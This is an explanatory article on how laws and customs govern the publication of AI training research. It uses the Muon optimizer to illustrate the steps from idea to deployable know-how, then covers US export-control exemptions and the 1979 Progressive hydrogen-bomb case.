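# Controls on publishing AI capability research, and the line between ideas and usable know-how

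## From an idea to a working AI system, and five ways to draw a line

Controls on publishing AI capability research are the laws, contracts, company rules and professional customs that determine which results about building AI systems may circulate freely. Capability research is work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less computing power or data. Governments have long restricted technical information about weapons and about civilian goods with military uses, and scientific journals have had to decide whether to print results that readers could use to cause harm. Both have usually tried to leave general knowledge unrestricted and withhold the details that would let someone build something dangerous. It is less clear that AI research can be divided this way, because the work needed to turn a general idea into a working system varies greatly from one result to the next.

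The core of a modern AI system is a model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, feeds the model data, and adjusts the weights a little at each step so that its predictions improve. Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides making a model into four parts: setting its goals, collecting and preparing data, choosing a learning method, and the training run that fixes the weights. A better training method improves one of these parts, so whoever receives it must still find the rest.

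### One method, shared seven ways

Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on computing to train one model, and a researcher finds a change to the training procedure that yields an equally good model for $100 million. The laboratory can save the difference, or spend the full $200 million and get a better model. These figures are invented but plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, at hundreds of millions of dollars. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both ways, as reduced computation and as improved performance. In one of its comparisons, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation.

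The invented method closely resembles Muon, a real optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's latest errors into adjustments of its weights. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and showed that it worked on small models. A team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI then scaled it up. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that Muon matched AdamW, the standard optimizer, with about 52% of the training computation.

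Suppose the laboratory reveals only that a halving is possible. A rival doesn't learn how to do it, but does learn that the method is worth searching for, and its engineers now have more than a hunch to support a request for computing time. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call the general problem an attention hazard. In their example, a scammer who sees how voice cloning could be useful may still have to convince a superior that it is worth the cost, and an authoritative demonstration helps.

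Stating the idea in one sentence removes most of the searching. For Muon, that sentence might be "Before you adjust a grid of weights, even out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it." A specialist could start work from that, but a person without training in the field could do nothing with it. The specialist would still have to find out how to do the evening-out with little compute, how strongly to apply it, and to which parts of the model. Each answer would take experiments and chips to run them on.

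A paper adds the formulas. Muon's core fits on three lines:

M(t) = μ·M(t−1) + G(t)

O(t) = NewtonSchulz(M(t)) ≈ U·Vᵀ

W(t) = W(t−1) − η·O(t)

Here W is a matrix (a grid) of weights and G is the gradient, which shows how the error changes as each weight changes. M is a running blend of past gradients, and μ sets how slowly the old ones fade. M can be factored into U·Σ·Vᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, so dropping Σ gives every direction equal strength. Newton–Schulz is a short loop of matrix multiplications that approximates U·Vᵀ without computing the factors. The learning rate η sets the step size.

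A competent reader can program this. When Liu and colleagues did so, they found that the advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they left the range that the 16-bit number format handles precisely. The team had to add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and rescale each matrix's update according to its longer side, because the updates had been too small for large matrices and too large for small ones. For a matrix of A rows and B columns, the corrected last line is W(t) = W(t−1) − η·(0.2·√max(A,B)·O(t) + λ·W(t−1)), where λ sets the strength of the decay. A reader who had only the earlier formulas would have needed time to find these corrections.

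Pseudocode lists the steps of a method in a mix of English and programming language. It helps most when the steps are hard to organise. Large training runs spread a model over many chips, and a common scheme lets each chip update its own share of the numbers independently. Muon needs the whole matrix at once, so Liu and colleagues give a fourteen-line procedure in which each chip gathers the full matrix, computes the update, keeps its own part and discards the rest. The recipient still has to write and debug the program and choose the settings. Authors sometimes leave the settings out on purpose, and *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists this as one way to publish a result in part.

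Once developers have running code, the programming is done. Moonshot released its own, and PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use, now includes Muon with a switch for Moonshot's rescaling. Developers still need data, chips, money, running time and judgement about settings. That judgement matters a lot. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a widely copied recipe for a small model and got up to a twofold speed-up by tuning only the learning rate, which is as large as the gain promised by Muon itself. Released code may also fail to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that code which depends on one organisation's private libraries is largely useless to everyone else.

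Not every recipient will get the full halving, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on the scale of computing, and that at small scales better algorithms may have contributed less than better hardware. A recipient with few chips may therefore gain less from a method than its inventors did. For Muon, however, Wen and colleagues found the largest gains in the smallest models.

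Anyone who has a model's trained weights can skip training altogether. They don't need to collect data, pay for a $100 million training run, or understand the method, but they do need a machine big enough to run the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published, Solaiman and colleagues calculate a minimum of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. Weights can also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed public instance as of December 2025.

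Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how to train it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable models, where the developer may withhold components such as the training data, from fully open ones, where code, weights, data and documentation are all public. Someone who downloads the laboratory's cheaper model can use and adapt it but may still not know how to train the next one at half the cost. The stages therefore have no single order. Hagendorff's scale of availability, which runs from a mere idea to a ready-made product, places source code above trained models, but for someone who only wants to use the system, the trained model ranks above the source code.

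Under hosted access, the laboratory keeps the model's weights on its own machines and charges for its answers. The customer needs no chips and hardly any skill, but doesn't control the model. In early 2025, GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 per million of output. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement structured access and describes it as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor customers and cut them off. The developer can do none of this once someone else has a copy of the weights.

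The laboratory also chooses when to share and with whom. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, including staged release, in which the developer opens the system up gradually. Ovadya and Whittlestone add release after a fixed delay, release after someone else replicates the result, and release only to applicants the developer has approved.

Two terms cover most of the range from an idea to a working AI system. An algorithmic insight is an idea, expressible in words or formulas without code, about how to design or train an AI system. Deployable knowledge is material that people can use with little further skill or effort, such as working code or model weights. Pseudocode falls between the two.

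### Four terms from law and laboratory practice

Something is dual-use if it has both civilian or beneficial uses and military or harmful ones. A cheaper training method is dual-use in an unusually broad sense, since it lowers the cost of a model that reads X-rays and of a model that writes fraudulent letters by the same factor. Hagendorff observes that the eventual user's intentions can differ from the scientist's, so a scientist's good faith does not ensure that the research will be used well.

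Prepublication review is a check by a government, sponsor, journal or employer before a result may be published. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reproduces a 2019 statement in which Google described its review. Google said it generally shares its research, but first considers how others might abuse it, how large the benefits and harms are, and how unusual the result is.

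US law treats it as an export, called a deemed export, when someone inside the country gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If the halved-cost method were controlled, a researcher in California could need a licence to explain it to a colleague on a work visa.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and cannot pass on in writing, such as an engineer's ability to tell from a training curve that a run is about to go wrong. It differs from knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Muon's missing weight decay was an example of the latter, and one paragraph in a paper was enough to pass it on. Tacit knowledge spreads mostly when people change jobs or work side by side, which a rule about papers does not restrict.

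### Why researchers publish and why they hold back

The strongest practical reason to publish is that other people find the mistakes. Wen and colleagues retested ten of the new optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (individual weights). The optimizers' inventors had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. None of the ten exceeded 1.4, and at the largest size the gain fell to about 1.1. Wen and colleagues concluded that many of the twofold claims came from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Others disagree about Muon. A separate test, *Muon* (2025), again found that it needed 48–52% of AdamW's computation. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that it matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, but those results compare the quality of the finished models and do not show that Muon halves the computation. The size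 of the saving is still unsettled, but outsiders can argue about it only because the method and the code are public. A company that had kept Muon secret might have gone on believing its own figure.

Publication also speeds up progress. Moonshot built on Jordan's method, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), two other Chinese developers have since trained models with Muon: Zhipu AI used it for GLM-5 and DeepSeek for V4. A third argument is that people who build protections against misuse work better when they can see the research. Ovadya and Whittlestone also report the reply that public information sometimes helps attackers more. In their example, a spammer who knows how a spam filter works can write messages that get past it.

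Much of the withholding is for commercial reasons unrelated to danger. A company that has found a way to halve its costs has reason to keep the method from its rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that algorithmic insights increasingly stay unpublished for commercial reasons, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data and training computation among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

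The safety argument for holding back research is that once a technology has become easy to obtain, nobody can make it hard to obtain again. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet. Delay may give people time to prepare, which is why computer-security researchers often report a flaw to the software's maker before they tell the public. Sceptics answer that another group will find and publish the result anyway, and that secrecy gives control to a few wealthy laboratories. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a "slow drip" problem, in which research advances by steps so small that no single one looks dangerous. Muon is an example. Weight decay, a rescaled update and a better way to divide work among chips all look like routine engineering, but according to Moonshot's figures, together they made it possible to halve the compute needed to train large models.

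### Five tests

Most of the rules that governments, journals and companies have tried rely on one or more of five tests to separate the information they restrict from the rest. The labels for these tests are not legal terms.

A status test depends on whether the information is public or meant to be. For example, an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may repeat anything in the company's press releases, however sensitive it might otherwise seem. An official applying this test to the halved-cost method would check whether the laboratory had posted the paper or intended to.

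A content test draws the line according to what the information contains. A locksmith can teach a class how pin locks work, but should not give out the measurements of the key to a particular shop. For the training method, a content test might separate the general principle of evening out the updates from the exact settings for a particular large run.

A purpose test classifies research by the reason it was done. Tax offices apply this kind of test to travel, letting a traveller deduct her flight and hotel if she went for business but not if she took the same trip for pleasure. For AI research, an official would ask whether the researcher set out to understand why training wastes computation or to ship a cheaper product.

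A form test depends on whether the material is ready to run. Formulas need someone to implement them, as sheet music needs a pianist, while working code and trained weights can be run as they are, like a punched paper roll in a player piano.

Under a threshold test, an inspector would count the FLOP used to train a model and check whether the total exceeded a set limit. The method behind the model would matter only through its effect on that total.

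Actual rules tend to mix the tests. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on what their export controls should cover. According to SIPRI, it generally exempts information in the public domain, which is a status test, and basic scientific research, which is a purpose test. Other information is controlled only if it is required for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and an official has to read the content to decide that.

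## What US export rules say about an AI research result

The United States mixes the tests in much the same way, in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and information. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles. A laboratory that has found a way to halve its training costs has to work out whether either set covers the method and, if so, whether it needs a licence to share the method with a particular foreigner.

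The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an item is "subject to the EAR" when it falls within the bureau's jurisdiction, and that this alone does not mean anyone needs a licence to export it. Apart from some stated exclusions, the jurisdiction covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, including ordinary goods such as office staplers. Other parts of the regulations set the licence requirements, and most of them depend on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into ten categories such as electronics and computers. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to most places without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries and blacklisted recipients.

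### "Technology" and "required"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to perform tasks such as installing and repairing it. The information can take any form, including a formula, a drawing or a conversation. Software is a separate category, defined as programs fixed in a tangible medium. Muon's three formulas and the settings for a large training run would therefore be technology, and the code that implements them would be software.

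"Necessary" is imprecise here. A lawyer could argue that the cost-halving method isn't necessary for developing AI models in general, because anyone can train a good model without it by spending twice as much. But an engineer would need the method to reproduce the laboratory's own cheaper model, so it is safer to assume that it counts as technology.

For items on the Commerce Control List, BIS uses the narrower term "required". The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule, which controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Required technology is only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS gives the example of an imaginary product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer can reach 399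 MHz with technologies A, B and C, and 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer needs all five to make the controlled product.

The 400 MHz example fits AI training badly because it assumes that a given set of technologies has one top speed, however much the manufacturer spends. A model's performance depends on the budget as well as the method. Suppose BIS listed all models scoring 80 or more on some test. A laboratory with $100 million to spend might reach 75 with the old training method and 80 with the new one, which makes the new method look like D or E. But a richer laboratory could reach 80 with the old method by spending $200 million, so officials would have to decide whose budget to assume.

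In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed definition of "peculiarly responsible." Twelve commenters objected that it was confusing and would greatly widen the controls. BIS agreed with them and dropped the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

The difficulty is hypothetical for the halved-cost method for now, because the Commerce Control List does not appear to have an entry for general methods of training AI models. The nearest entry, 4E091, covers the weights of certain advanced closed models, and according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, BIS has told its enforcement officials not to enforce the 2025 rule that added it. A secret training method is therefore most likely EAR99, but it could still come under tighter control. If engineers developed a method specifically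 for a listed product, such as a military aircraft, the technology entry for that product might cover it. BIS can also use temporary entries for items it has not yet decided how to classify, as it did in January 2020 for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial images. The government can also impose a licence requirement by order, as it did on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

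### How publication takes a result outside the EAR

Two sections of the EAR matter most to researchers. The first, *§ 734.7 Published* (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers information that is already public or on its way to becoming so. Unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This can be done through a public website, an open library, or a conference that interested members of the public can attend. Some encryption software and some ready-to-use files for making guns remain controlled after publication, but there is no such exception for AI.

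The section also covers a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm before publication, when an author submits it intending it to become public if accepted. The recipients can be co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, organisers of open conferences, or researchers doing fundamental research, and they can be abroad.

The second section, 734.8, applies earlier, when researchers have results but haven't yet sent them to anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places these results outside the EAR if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national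 security reasons.

BIS mostly judges whether researchers intend to publish by whether they are free to do so. Some prepublication reviews don't take away that freedom. A reviewer may check that a paper doesn't spoil a patent application, provided this delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may run their own release systems. Researchers may also voluntarily submit work to the US government for review, as long as they follow any resulting controls.

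A private safety review is not on this list. A foundation might pay for AI research on condition that it may block any paper it considers dangerous. Under the section's wording, the researchers would then not be free to publish without restriction, so their results would be subject to the EAR until the foundation cleared them. A note to the section explains that results also become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, as when researchers publish a paper but restrict the code. The note does not distinguish between withholding for profit and withholding for safety.

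The exemption covers working code as well as ideas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had exempted only technology in its 2015 draft. Thirty-two commenters asked it to add software or source code, some arguing that researchers may record their findings in code as well as prose. BIS agreed in 2016 but refused to exempt physical products of research, because it thought the reasons for the exemption applied only to technology and software. A university that releases a complete training program is therefore in the same legal position as one that publishes a sentence about evening out the training updates, even though the program saves its recipients far more work.

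### The definition from 1985

The wording goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American research. The directive required the government to classify any results of federally funded fundamental research that it needed to control for national security. The government could not restrict unclassified research or its publication unless a statute provided otherwise.

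Its definition of fundamental research was longer than the one in today's EAR. The version reproduced by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covers "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The definition therefore included applied work from the beginning and separated open research from closed research.

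During the 2015–16 revision, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS replied that this was incorrect, since it can control unclassified technology under the EAR. The reply can be reconciled with the directive, which makes classification the means of restricting research that qualifies as fundamental. If researchers accept a publication restriction that disqualifies their project, the directive no longer protects it, and BIS can control the results without anyone classifying them.

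Until 2016, whether research counted as fundamental depended partly on where it took place. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, reproduces the older EAR text, which had separate rules for universities, federal laboratories and companies. University research normally counted as fundamental, while company research counted only from the time, and to the extent, that the researchers were free to make it public. BIS has since merged these rules into one. It still presumes that university research is fundamental unless the facts don't fit the definition.

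### The halved-cost method in five situations

Suppose a university group discovers the halved-cost method and plans to publish it, and no sponsor has a say over publication. The method is outside the EAR even before the group starts writing the paper, so no licence question arises. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental whether or not a journal ever accepts it. A professor in the group can also teach the unpublished method in a university course with foreign students. This follows from official questions and answers that the Bureau printed with the regulations until 2016 and then moved to its website.

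Another of those answers concerns a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results in advanced ceramics. BIS replied that she probably needed no licence if she had done the work at the university and no contract restricted its release. It added that she should assume the visitor would be debriefed afterwards about anything of military value. The officials therefore knew that exempt information could still be useful to a foreign military.

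Suppose a company makes the same discovery and keeps it as a trade secret. The method is subject to the EAR, but it is probably EAR99 technology, which needs no licence for most foreign destinations. The company could send it to its London office without asking BIS, but would need to check before sending it to an embargoed country. If BIS later listed AI training methods, the company might need a licence for London as well. The new entry would not affect the university group as long as the group remained free to publish.

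Six months later the company decides to publish, and its researchers send a draft to a conference in Vienna. The draft is outside the EAR, even though the conference is abroad and the organisers haven't accepted it. Information can fall outside the EAR slightly before submission. Under the older official answers, a company researcher who has cleared internal review, and may publish everything she wants to share, can discuss it with a foreign colleague before the paper appears. Only what the company has cleared is outside the EAR. If the draft contains Muon-like formulas but the company withholds the settings it uses for its largest runs, those settings are still subject to the EAR.

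A speaker can rely on a conference to put her paper outside the EAR only if the conference is open. According to BIS's answers, organisers may restrict attendance to leading researchers, invite them individually, and charge a fee reasonably related to the costs. But if they forbid the audience to take notes, the conference is not open.

Whether the EAR covers the results of a sponsored university project depends on the contract. If a chip company pays for the work and reserves sixty days to look for patentable inventions, the results stay outside the EAR because the delay is temporary. If the contract instead lets the company decide whether to keep the results as trade secrets, they no longer count as fundamental research and become subject to the EAR, even if the company never uses this veto. BIS applies this rule even where the company would need the researchers' voluntary cooperation to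 keep the results secret. If the company gives up the veto or the veto expires, the results qualify as fundamental research again.

The rules also cover information that a sponsor gives to a university. Under the older answers, a company could share proprietary information without a licence with a university team that included a Chinese national, if the company had no right to keep that information out of the team's publications. If the parties had agreed not to publish it, the company needed a licence or a licence exception. Today's wording leads to a similar result, because the exemption for fundamental research does not cover controlled information supplied as an input to the research.

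In the last situation, a company engineer in California explains the secret method to a colleague from abroad. BIS treats this as a deemed export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. It covers speech, writing and any inspection that actually reveals the technology. Having a password to the file does not count if the colleague never opens it.

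The engineer can usually have this conversation about a probable EAR99 method without a licence, but could need one for listed technology. BIS gives the example of a company scientist working on high-powered lasers who wants to compare unpublished results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. He probably needs a licence while the company can still withhold the work, but not once it has cleared everything for publication.

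The formulas are identical in all five situations, and so is the saving they offer a recipient. The differences come from contracts and decisions to publish. The EAR's main test for research results therefore depends on a result's status, which can depend on small details. In one of the older answers, a doctoral thesis on listed technology counted as publicly available if it was on the open shelves of the university library and listed in the catalogue. If it was available only elsewhere in the university, the author might need a licence to post a copy to a colleague overseas, unless the research had been fundamental.

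### The narrower exemptions for weapons information

The State Department's rules give more weight to content. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify defence articles. The definition excludes information in the public domain, basic marketing descriptions, and general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities.

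A general training method is unlikely to be technical data, because it isn't particular to any weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016, when describing the boundary between the two sets of rules, that information does not fall under the ITAR merely because someone could use it with a defence article. If a contractor adapted the method to train a missile's target-recognition system, that version would more likely be technical data.

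That contractor would have trouble relying on the exclusion for commonly taught principles while the optimizer was new, because it would not yet be commonly taught. A few years later, when PyTorch includes it and students use it for homework, the same formulas may well qualify. The result of a content test like this therefore also changes over time, but it changes as teaching changes, not when the owner chooses.

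BIS proposed similar wording for the EAR in 2015. Its rules already exempted anything taught in a university's catalogue courses, and the draft would have described the exempt material as general principles "commonly taught in schools". Twenty-seven commenters pointed out that courses with advanced or novel content might lose their exemption. BIS hadn't intended that and went back to the old wording.

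The ITAR also has a status test, but with fewer ways to pass it. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list of public channels, which includes newsstands, public libraries, patents and second-class mailing privileges. A conference counts only if it is open to the public and held in the United States, so the Vienna conference would not. According to the University of South Florida's *Basic Info*, information can also enter the public domain through public release in any form, if the responsible government department approves it first. Neither list includes the internet, whereas the EAR treats posting on a public website as publication and requires no approval.

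The ITAR's exemption for fundamental research is also narrower than the EAR's. It covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, while researchers elsewhere can qualify under the EAR, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. An AI company whose result did count as technical data could not use the ITAR exemption, even if it planned to publish everything.

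### Is the definition circular?

The EAR's definition of fundamental research looks circular, because researchers may share their results freely if the research is fundamental, and it is fundamental if people ordinarily share its results. The wording does not require the work to be fundamental in the everyday sense. A group that trims 3% from the running time of one program qualifies if it is free to publish, but a company team that works out why neural networks learn does not qualify if its employer keeps the explanation secret.

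An official can apply the definition without knowing how BIS has classified the research, so it is not logically circular. She can read the sponsor's contract, ask whether the company has cleared the paper, and find out what people in the field usually do with such results. The stronger objection is that the word "fundamental" adds nothing to the definition. BIS more or less conceded this in 2016, when it removed the references to basic and applied research. It explained that the core concept was research that people will publish and share broadly without restriction, and that defining basic and applied research would not change the outcome of any analysis.

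The word "ordinarily" makes the exemption partly circular. If nearly all AI companies kept their training methods secret, it would be harder to claim that researchers in this field ordinarily publish such results, which would weaken the exemption for those who still wanted to be open. Section 734.7 would still cover anything they actually published or submitted, but they might lose the freedom to discuss results with foreign colleagues before the draft was ready.

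A more serious objection is that the test ignores how dangerous the technology is. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the halved-cost method, a company might need a licence to email it to one foreign customer, yet could post it on a public website without one, for anyone in the world to read. In 2015, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rules don't require the material to stay up for any length of time. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS recorded both comments and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

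Self-interest usually deters companies from using this loophole, because publishing a valuable method to avoid a licence application also gives the method to competitors. BIS relies on the same reluctance when it decides which descriptions of a system are non-proprietary and so fall outside the EAR. It asks whether the owner would readily share the information with competitors, which it calls a "fairly reliable test". But professors build their careers on publishing, and some companies release their methods and models to win users, so self-interest does little to stop them from releasing something harmful.

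The argument for the status test is that its outcome is usually predictable and officials don't have to judge the science. BIS has had trouble sorting information by content. In the same revision, it struck the word "general" from an exclusion for system descriptions because the word could be ambiguous and subjective. It also abandoned an exclusion for information on an item's basic function or purpose, partly because the phrase was too vague. AI research would require harder distinctions than these fairly simple ones. To judge Muon by its content, an official would have to decide whether a paragraph on weight decay states a general principle or gives practical know-how, and how much difference it makes. Even specialists, Wen and colleagues and Moonshot's own team, reached very different figures for how much Muon saves. Under the status test, the official only needs to find out whether the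 paper is public or its authors are free to publish it.

The rules are least predictable inside companies that have not decided what to publish. Until the laser scientist's employer clears his results, BIS can tell him only that he "probably" needs a licence, and even that depends on why the company is reviewing his work. An AI company may take months to decide which parts of a training method to publish, and until then its engineers have to treat the whole method as subject to the EAR.

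## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

A company can take an ordinary training method outside the EAR by posting it on a website, but posting a nuclear weapon design does not free it from legal control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves this category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

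Information counts as Restricted Data because of its content, regardless of who produced it. If a physicist works out a bomb design on her own, using only library books, the design is Restricted Data from the moment she thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to disclose the data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The Act also lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

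In 1979 the government used that power against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Robert Warren, a federal district judge, had to decide whether the magazine could print the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together an account of how the bomb works from published material and interviews. He and his editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons, and that official secrecy protected nobody.

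### The government's case and the injunction

The government learned of the article from the magazine, whose managing editor sent it to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that portion so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

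Knoll's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government replied that some of the article had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become secret once someone combined them, if the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

Warren accepted the first answer and leaned towards the second. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on American nuclear weapons, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article, and Warren agreed that some vital concepts were not public. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones, ask the right questions and guess well. He compared this with the work of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few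 of the people who could buy the magazine could have done the calculation. Because Warren found unpublished concepts in the article, he never had to decide whether the government may suppress an article in which every fact is already in print.

Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build one sooner. He mentioned that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because he didn't distinguish between countries that lacked the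 idea and countries that lacked the industry.

The harder problem was that an order stopping publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the papers described past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. He compared Morland's article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which the Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could block.

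Warren's main reason was the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the error could be corrected later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result could be nuclear annihilation. This argument depends on the size of the disaster and hardly at all on its probability. Warren found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", yet elsewhere in the ruling he wrote only that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

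Before ruling, Judge Warren offered the parties a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine declined. On 26 March he barred publication of the technical portions, which he thought readers did not need in order to debate nuclear policy. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* adds that he ordered the magazine to account for every copy and lock up its notes. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

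### Secrets on the library shelf

By June the magazine had a better argument, because a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found weapons reports on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In remarks that Minnesota Public Radio (1979) recorded, Knoll said that one report had been there for at least three years and that the librarian remembered the researcher because he wasn't a foreigner.

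The government agreed that this report revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret of the bomb, but Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a thesis could become public by being on an open library shelf, but the reports' presence on one did not help *The Progressive*, because the government had never meant to release them.

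Newspapers and a magazine had also printed pieces that touched on the secret, but Warren dismissed them as speculation. In his view, their readers would find various ideas that might or might not matter, whereas Morland had given an accurate and complete account. A content test of this kind therefore depends partly on how reliable the source is. A sentence that is harmless as a guess can be forbidden when someone who appears to know states it confidently.

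Weapons scientists disagreed about what was already public. In April 1979 Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, sent Bethe several documents that he thought bore "directly and importantly" on the case, four of them derived from disclosures by a Soviet physicist in 1976. Kidder's letter remained classified until 2001, so the public could not consider it during the case. The Federation of American Scientists (2002) has since published the correspondence.

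### How the case ended

Meanwhile other people set out to show that the supposed secret was already public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government classified a letter by physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, and seven newspapers printed it. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own history of the case, reports that the court record included more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the key concepts.

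Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, then wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. About half the letter described the bomb and its history, and the rest was a denunciation. The reporter Robert Gillette judged that it gave few engineering details but appeared to go far beyond any earlier public disclosure of the bomb's principles. The government obtained an order against Berkeley's student newspaper, but *The Press Connection*, a small paper in Madison, printed the letter on 16 September.

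The Justice Department gave up the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports that it would seek dismissal of the orders against both publications, though a spokesman left further legal action open. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated 1 October, contains only the word "DISMISSED" and gives no reasoning. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court has ruled on whether a synthesis of public facts can be secret, and later disputes over free speech have mostly concerned computer code.

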